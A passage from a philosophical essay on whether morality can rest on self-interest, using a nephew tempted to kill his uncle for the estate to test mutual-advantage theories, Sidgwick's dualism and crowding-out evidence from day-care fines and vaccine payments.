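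Vanderschraaf criticized Gauthier for putting moral ideas such as property rights into the starting point of a bargain that was supposed to produce them. Eriksson thinks Vanderschraaf does something similar when he requires only that people contribute if they can. That condition is fair, but purely self-interested people have no reason to adopt it.

Van Schoelandt distinguishes the claim that mutual advantage cannot protect the vulnerable from the claims that it may not and that it probably won't. Vanderschraaf's game refutes the first claim. Van Schoelandt concedes that nobody can guarantee this protection, and thinks defenders of mutual advantage should argue that a guarantee is too much to ask. How likely the vulnerable are to be protected depends on circumstances that researchers can investigate, such as how many people are vulnerable and what would enable them to contribute.

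Sugden offers a simpler model, based on a custom among British workers before the welfare state. When a worker fell ill, the others took up a collection for him, and anyone who refused to pay risked getting nothing if he fell ill himself. Sugden adds a few members who can never pay but who always count as having paid. As long as there are not too many of them, no single worker gains by refusing to pay.

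But the workers could change the rule together. Suppose the club has twenty members, two of whom can never pay. Each week one member, chosen at random, falls ill, and every other member who can pay gives the sick member a dollar. The eighteen who can pay would each save ten cents a week on average by removing the other two. If they cared only about themselves, they would vote to do it.

Sugden thinks real workers would be ashamed to refuse help to a man who is unable to join on the usual terms, because refusing would be inhumane. The rule "everyone who is well should pay" is easily extended to "everyone who is well should pay if they can". Once the generous rule exists, both self-interest and morality support keeping it, and Sugden asks what more anyone could want. This is a good answer for a follower of Hume, who can appeal to humanity as well as to mutual advantage. It doesn't help someone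 who accepts premise 1 of the fragility argument, because he would have to regard the workers' shame as a feeling that costs them ten cents a week.

### Settling for a smaller morality

Others accept that mutual advantage supports only a modest set of rules. In *The Libertarian Idea* (1988), the philosopher Jan Narveson wrote that we have reason to accept morality because other people can attack us and we can all gain by cooperating. According to the Stanford entry, theories that stress protection from attack lead toward a small state that does little more than keep the peace.

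A morality that mainly tells people to leave one another alone is easier to extend to the weak than one that tells people to support one another. Feeding a helpless man takes food and time, whereas not attacking him usually requires no sacrifice. But if I leave others alone because I want them to leave me alone, I gain nothing by leaving alone someone who could never attack me. Leaving a helpless man alone can also require a sacrifice, since it would cost the nephew a fortune.

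Michael Moehler, in *Minimal Morality* (2018), limits his theory in a different way. He thinks people who share moral ideals can settle their disputes by appealing to those ideals. He offers his own principle only for deep conflicts, in which people share no moral principle that could settle the matter and are ready to fight. Under this principle, they should divide the disputed goods so that everyone gets at least enough to live on, if there is enough, and divide the rest according to bargaining power.

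Two villages might both want a river's water, which is worth 100 a year. If they fought, half of the value would be wasted, the stronger village would get the other 50, and the weaker would get nothing. A standard solution in bargaining theory gives each village what it would get by fighting plus half of what they save by not fighting, which comes to 75 for the stronger and 25 for the weaker. But if the weaker village needs 30 to survive, Moehler's principle starts it at 30 instead of zero. That leaves 20 to divide equally, so the stronger village gets 60 and the weaker gets 40.

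Moehler argues that this is the only principle that prudent people could agree on, because those without enough to live on will go on fighting. Messina and Wiens (2020), in *Morals From Rationality Alone?*, rebuilt his argument as a formal game and found that it works only with assumptions that go beyond ordinary self-interested rationality. As they reconstruct it, Moehler compares his principle with only two others, each of which gives everything to one side, but the villages have many more options. For example, a division of 70 and 30 would also let the weaker village survive, and the stronger village would prefer it to 60 and 40. Messina and Wiens conclude that Moehler cannot keep his principle while claiming that prudence alone supports it.

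Moehler also relies on Hobbes's assumption that even the weakest party can kill the strongest. If the weaker village could do no damage, the stronger one would have no prudent reason to leave it any water.

Scanlon also thinks that his theory covers only part of morality, namely what we owe to people to whom we can justify ourselves, but he can say that other parts protect those it leaves out. A man who tortures a deer for fun may not be violating any principle in that part, but Scanlon can say that the man has other reasons to stop, such as the deer's pain. Beaudry takes a similar view of severe intellectual disability, on which agreements for mutual benefit are a good model for dealings between strangers who can bargain, but a guardian's duty to a child is a better model for what we owe to people who cannot.

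A defender of self-interest grounding cannot divide morality up like this, because he believes that there are no reasons of any other kind.

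## Whether other foundations for morality hold any better

A nephew who spares his uncle only for his own benefit may kill him once he can do so safely. This counts against self-interest in particular only if something else would restrain him more securely. Other grounds for the rule against killing have to meet the same two standards, reliability and stability under reflection.

### Sympathy

A nephew who is fond of his uncle doesn't wonder whether the doctor is careless enough to miss an overdose. But fondness changes, and after six months of broken nights he may feel little except a wish for it all to be over. If his uncle is in pain, pity may also incline him toward the overdose.

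People also sympathize with some victims more than others. Batson's volunteers were more willing to take a stranger's electric shocks if they thought she was like them. In *Self-Interest* (1997), the philosopher David Schmidtz cites Geoffrey Sayre-McCord's reading of Hume, on which sympathy cannot produce a harmonious society until people correct it. People's sympathies differ, so they need a general point of view that all of them can adopt. Sayre-McCord doesn't think this should be the view of a perfectly impartial observer, because nobody has access to such a view and people who claim to speak for it usually attribute their own sympathies to it.

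With this correction, the nephew can recognize that his uncle's life matters as much tonight as it did last year, when he still enjoyed the man's company. But he has to act on this judgment without the feeling, and he may ask why he should.

### Duty for its own sake

One answer to why a man shouldn't kill his uncle for the estate is that it would be wrong, and that this is reason enough. Prichard thought no other answer was possible. If the man accepts it, his reason doesn't vary with his mood, the size of the estate or the chance of detection. It also applies to people he dislikes and people who can do nothing for him. If he acts on it, he is as reliable as anyone could be, and reflection won't weaken it unless he comes to think that his sense of duty is only a product of his upbringing.

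Hull argues in *How Can Morality Be In My Interest?* that if people ever do what is right, something must move them to do it, so they must have moral interests as well as selfish ones. But some people seem to have very weak moral interests, and telling Hume's knave that theft is wrong won't strengthen his.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on egoism describes two replies. One is that a moral judgment doesn't have to be able to motivate the person it concerns, since we don't always withdraw a judgment when we learn that nothing could have persuaded the wrongdoer. This may be correct, but it doesn't help the victim. The other is that the judgment only has to be able to motivate fully rational people. Its defenders then need to show that the knave is irrational, which Gauthier tried to do and, according to his critics, failed.

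A strong sense of duty can also lead people to do wrong. Schmidtz notes that taking a moral point of view doesn't guarantee agreement, so people who are sincerely trying to do right can end up bitterly opposed. An assassin who thinks his country requires a death may be willing to die for it himself, so fear of prison won't restrain him as it would usually restrain a selfish nephew.

### Reward and punishment after death

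Religious believers can answer the fragility argument more completely than Epicurus or Hobbes could. If God sees everything and punishes every wrong, then no one ever benefits from breaking a constraint, and premise 2 is false. Sidgwick thought that if God rewarded and punished people in this way, promoting everyone's happiness would always be in each person's interest.

A nephew who spares his uncle only because he is afraid of hell is still acting out of self-interest. *Ethical Egoism and Biblical Self-Interest* (Moreland, 1997) collects biblical passages that seem to appeal to this motive, including the commandment in Exodus to honor one's parents "that your days may be prolonged in the land". A believer may obey for other reasons, such as love of God, but then the threat of punishment is not what justifies the rule for him.

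A believer's restraint is also only as firm as his belief. On Saturday night the nephew may doubt whether hell exists, or plan to repent when he is old. If his faith was his only reason to spare his uncle, he has no reason to do so once he loses it.

Religion may still make people behave better. Ruberto (2024), in *Divine Prosociality*, pooled 39 experiments with the dictator game, in which one person decides how to divide money with another who has no say. Believers tended to be more generous. The game doesn't show whether they gave more because they feared punishment, sympathized with the other player or grew up in communities where people give.

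### Sidgwick's dualism of practical reason

Sidgwick considered divine reward because he saw no other way to make ethics consistent. He found it reasonable for a person to aim at his own greatest happiness, since the distinction between one individual and another is real and fundamental. But he also thought he should promote everyone's happiness, and wrote that he saw this as clearly as any axiom in arithmetic.

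These two principles usually require the same conduct. But suppose that a soldier can save five comrades by throwing himself on a grenade. He should do it according to impartial benevolence but run according to egoism. If he will be rewarded in another life, the principles agree. Sidgwick looked for an intuition that people who do their duty will be rewarded, as clear as his intuition about benevolence. He found only a strong wish that they would be, and he observed that most human wishes are disappointed.

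He did not conclude that people should abandon morality if there is no such reward. Sympathy, education and self-interest would still lead them to keep its rules in ordinary cases. But in the rare cases where a person recognized that duty and self-interest conflicted, practical reason would be "divided against itself" and would not move him either way, so whichever of his other impulses was stronger would decide.

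Sidgwick ended the first edition of *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) with a bleaker paragraph, in which he said that without a belief in a moral order, the long effort to describe perfectly rational conduct was bound to fail. In *Supplement to the Methods of Ethics* (1877), he explained that he had cut most of this paragraph from the second edition, but the problem remained. *Sidgwick, Origen, and the Reconciliation of Egoism and Morality* connects the problem with his lifelong research into psychic phenomena. If he had found evidence that people survive death, it would at least have been possible for duty to be rewarded later.

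Sidgwick also asked whether we may believe in a moral order simply because ethics would otherwise contradict itself. He thought the answer depended on how we justify other beliefs. If science also relies on assumptions that we accept only because we are strongly inclined to and because our other beliefs would not fit together without them, it is harder to reject a similar assumption in ethics. But we can also remove a contradiction by giving up one of the beliefs that produce it. Most philosophers who think a person has reasons to pursue both his own happiness and other people's would say that neither kind of reason settles by itself what he should do. The soldier then has to weigh the two, which may be difficult but isn't contradictory.

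Impartial benevolence might not protect the uncle either. If the nephew gave the estate to famine relief, it might save a hundred lives, and his uncle has only a few months to live. On a simple calculation, the benevolent act is to kill him before he signs the new will. Utilitarians can reply, as rule egoists do, that people usually get such calculations wrong and should follow a rule instead. But they then face Smart's charge of rule worship.

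### Why be prudent?

So far we have assumed that self-interest gives people reasons, and asked whether anything else does. Parfit questioned that assumption with the present-aim theory. In its simplest version, a person has most reason to do whatever best satisfies his present desires.

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry's example, I know that I will want a good pension when I am old, but my current desires for myself don't include one. Suppose my life as a whole would go best if I started saving today. Rational egoism implies that I ought to save, but according to the present-aim theory I have no reason to, because I don't yet want a pension.

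An egoist may find this absurd. But he has trouble explaining why it matters who has a toothache if it doesn't matter when, and a defender of the present-aim theory can make the same argument about desires. Egoism is therefore open to attack both from moralists, who ask why I should ignore other people, and from defenders of the present-aim theory, who ask why I shouldn't ignore the old man I will become.

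This doesn't show that the present-aim theory is true, and most people think it is foolish not to save for old age. But it deprives egoists of a common argument. They often suggest that everyone accepts reasons of self-interest, and that only morality, which requires something extra, needs a special defense. The present-aim theory requires even less than egoism, so by the same argument egoism needs a special defense too.

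Schmidtz similarly argues that our reasons and motives for being prudent are just as contingent as those for being moral. Yet philosophers have spent centuries on "Why be moral?", while "Why be prudent?" sounds like a joke. Elsewhere he observes that the instrumental theory doesn't assume people care about their own welfare, and some people do want to drink themselves to death.

"Why be prudent?" probably sounds like a joke because almost everybody already cares about his own future. But almost everybody also cares about not being a murderer. If a person's reasons come from what he cares about, most people have a reason to be prudent and a reason not to murder, and a few people lack one or the other. Rational egoists, however, deny that a person's reasons depend on what he cares about.

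Some philosophers think that prudence and concern for others have the same source. According to Badhwar's *Altruism Versus Self-Interest* (1993), Thomas Nagel treats both as structural features of practical reason but counts only concern for others as moral. Catherine Wilson thinks prudence sometimes has a moral dimension because it is a relation between a present self and a future self. For example, a man who ruins his health at twenty harms his sixty-year-old self, who had no say in the matter.

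The nephew's restraint also depends on prudence. Suppose the police could identify him from evidence thirty years after the murder. This gives him a reason to spare his uncle only if he has reason now to care about his own life at seventy. Many people smoke, overeat or fail to save, which suggests that concern for one's own future is not very reliable either.

### Whether a price weakens a rule

Self-interest might also be a worse ground for morality than others because people who think of a rule in terms of what they gain by keeping it may lose their other reasons for keeping it. Economists call this effect "crowding out".

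The best-known evidence comes from *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), a 20-week study of ten private day-care centers in Haifa, Israel. The centers closed at 4 p.m., and a teacher had to stay when parents were late. For the first four weeks, the researchers only counted late arrivals. In the fifth week, six randomly chosen centers introduced a fine of 10 shekels (less than $3) for parents who came more than ten minutes late. They removed the fine at the start of the seventeenth week. The table gives the average number of late arrivals per center each week.

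| | Weeks 1–4, no fines | Weeks 5–16, fines in six centers | Weeks 17–20, no fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Six centers that introduced the fine** | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| **Four centers that never did** | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled under the fine and didn't fall after the fine ended. Gneezy and Rustichini suggested that parents had at first seen the teacher's staying late as a kindness they shouldn't abuse. The fine led them to treat her time as something they could buy, and they kept treating it that way after the fine was removed.

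But the researchers also offered another explanation, in which the parents had been selfish all along. Before the fine, parents didn't know what the center would do if they were often late, and it might have refused to keep their children. They concluded from the small fine that nothing worse would happen, and still believed this after the fine was removed. The researchers could not rule out either explanation.

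Fines can also work. In 2013, the French town of Asnières-sur-Seine began charging parents who picked up their children late from its 32 children's centers. *La construction d'une sanction* (Deschamps and Pénin, 2014) found that late pickups fell from about 159 a month to 96. The town had consulted parents in advance and explained how lateness burdened the staff. The charge rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude children as a last resort. The study had no comparison group, and the town made these changes together, so we can't tell which mattered. But the result shows that a penalty needn't replace a moral reason, and may even remind people of it.

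*Economic Incentives and Social Preferences* (Bowles and Polanía-Reyes, 2012) surveyed 50 experiments and found that payments often crowded out people's other motives and more rarely strengthened them. In one experiment, children under two eagerly helped an adult reach an object, but they helped 40 percent less often after receiving a toy for it.

Larger studies since then have been more reassuring. In Sweden, researchers offered 1,131 randomly chosen people 200 kronor (about $24) for a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine and offered 3,888 others nothing. The payment raised the share who had the first dose by four percentage points. Schneider, Campos-Mercade and colleagues (2023) then followed both groups in *Financial incentives for vaccination do not have negative unintended consequences*. People who had received the offer were no less likely to have a second or third dose without payment,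 or to think they had a moral duty to be vaccinated. The study was big enough to rule out even fairly small harmful effects. *Payment for ecosystem services and crowding of conservation behavior* combined experiments with 2,894 people who use natural resources, and also found no sign that they conserved less once payments stopped.

*Vaccine Incentives Harm Intrinsic Motivation* (2025) reports an experiment with 513 people who were hesitant about vaccination. One in seven were willing to be vaccinated without payment but declined when asked to consider a payment. Participants already had doubts, and considering a payment also made them see the vaccine as less safe, so suspicion may explain the result better than a loss of moral feeling.

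These experiments did not test moral justification, because the researchers changed what people would gain or lose, not what they believed made the act right or wrong. Parents in Haifa could pay the fine and still believe there were other reasons to be punctual. If the norm-based explanation of their behavior is correct, it explains their motives, which can differ from justification, as in Williams's account of truthfulness.

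The Haifa study does illustrate an important distinction between fines and fees, though. A parking fine is a penalty for doing something wrong, while a parking fee is the price of doing something permitted. Someone who grounds morality in self-interest has difficulty keeping these apart, because he sees a prison sentence for murder only as a drawback to weigh by how likely it is.

### What economics students learn

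Economics courses come closer to testing the effect of a theory, because they teach students to analyze people as self-interested. In 1993 Frank, Gilovich and Regan reported that economics students defected in about 60 percent of one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, compared with about 39 percent for other students. The gap may exist only because selfish people choose to study economics. Conversable Economist's *Does Economics Make You a Bad Person* (2014) points out that economics might also make students more willing to admit to selfishness, or more selfish in classroom games, without changing how they behave elsewhere.

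To separate these possibilities, researchers have to measure the same students before and after a course. *Does studying economics make you selfish?* (Girardi, Mamunuru and colleagues, 2024) compared changes among students in four intermediate microeconomics courses at the University of Massachusetts Amherst with changes among students who weren't taking them. It measured selfishness by what students did in experiments as well as by what they said about themselves. The courses had no discernible effect on how selfish the students were or how selfish they thought other people were, regardless of the course content.

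This was one semester at one university, and the students had presumably met the idea of self-interested agents before. But studies of working economists suggest the same. Some professional associations base their dues on the income members report, so members can save money by lying. *Does Studying Economics Make You Selfish?* (Schwitzgebel, 2008) describes research that found similar rates of underreporting among economists, sociologists and political scientists. Schwitzgebel, a philosopher, compares this with his own research on ethics professors, who don't seem to behave much better than anyone else.

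Economists who assume that people are selfish are usually trying to predict prices, not claiming that selfishness is right. The studies are therefore weak evidence about what would happen if people came to believe premise 1 of the fragility argument. They do suggest that the theories people learn in class have fairly little effect on their habits. If so, the uncle has less to fear from a nephew who has read egoist philosophers than the argument implies, as long as the nephew doesn't act on what he has read.

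### Keeping a rule for several reasons

Every foundation has weaknesses, so it seems sensible to rely on more than one. Most people who never kill are afraid of prison, sympathize with other people and think killing is wrong.

Suppose that fear of detection, affection and conscience would each be enough to stop the nephew, and that each fails on one night in a hundred. If they fail independently, all three fail together on one night in a million. But they may not be independent. If the nephew discovers that his uncle swindled his father, he may lose his affection, decide that his uncle deserves to die and convince himself that nobody would blame him. Still, fear of detection and affection usually fail for different reasons, so having both is much safer than having only one.

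A society also benefits if its members keep the same rule for different reasons. Schmidtz remarks that people who don't care whether morality serves their interests may still be compassionate by nature, want to follow what their parents taught them, or expect to be judged in the next life. No single argument would persuade all these people to abandon the rule.

Appeals to self-interest could undermine this arrangement by weakening, or crowding out, the other reasons. Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup (2025), in *Why Incentives Don't Crowd Out Prosocial Motivation*, argue that this is unlikely when people already have both selfish and unselfish reasons for what they do. People like to show that they are generous, and someone who accepts money for giving to charity can no longer show this clearly. But vaccination protects both the recipient and others, so it was never clear proof of generosity, and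 payment does little to change how generous it looks. Their experiments supported this prediction. Keeping promises is similar, since everyone knows that an honest shopkeeper also benefits from her honesty.

The harder objection is that the grounds may conflict. They usually agree, but on Saturday night self-interest favors killing the uncle and conscience forbids it. One way to decide is to add up the reasons. Without remorse, the murder was worth 89 to the nephew. If his uncle's life counts as a reason of 500 against it, he will leave the medicine alone. But if the estate were worth 1,000, the murder would be worth 980 to him, which outweighs the 500, and he would go ahead. Counting the uncle's life as a reason makes him safer, but it does not protect him as a constraint would.

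Schmidtz avoids this by holding that morality has more than one core, each with its own grounds. One concerns which goals a person should choose for his own life, and here a broad kind of self-interest is relevant. Another concerns how people should treat one another, and it limits how they may pursue their goals. He doesn't derive these limits from self-interest, because self-interest can favor one's inner circle at everyone else's expense, whereas morality requires some respect for outsiders too. On this view, the nephew may consider his own good when he chooses a career or decides whether to move in with his uncle, but not when he decides whether to kill him.

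The uncle is then protected even when the estate is large. Self-interest still gives the nephew an extra motive on ordinary nights and makes the rule easier to teach. But when it conflicts with the respect he owes his uncle, the respect has to take priority, and someone who shares Sidgwick's doubts will ask why. The answer can't appeal to self-interest, since that is what the nephew would have to set aside.
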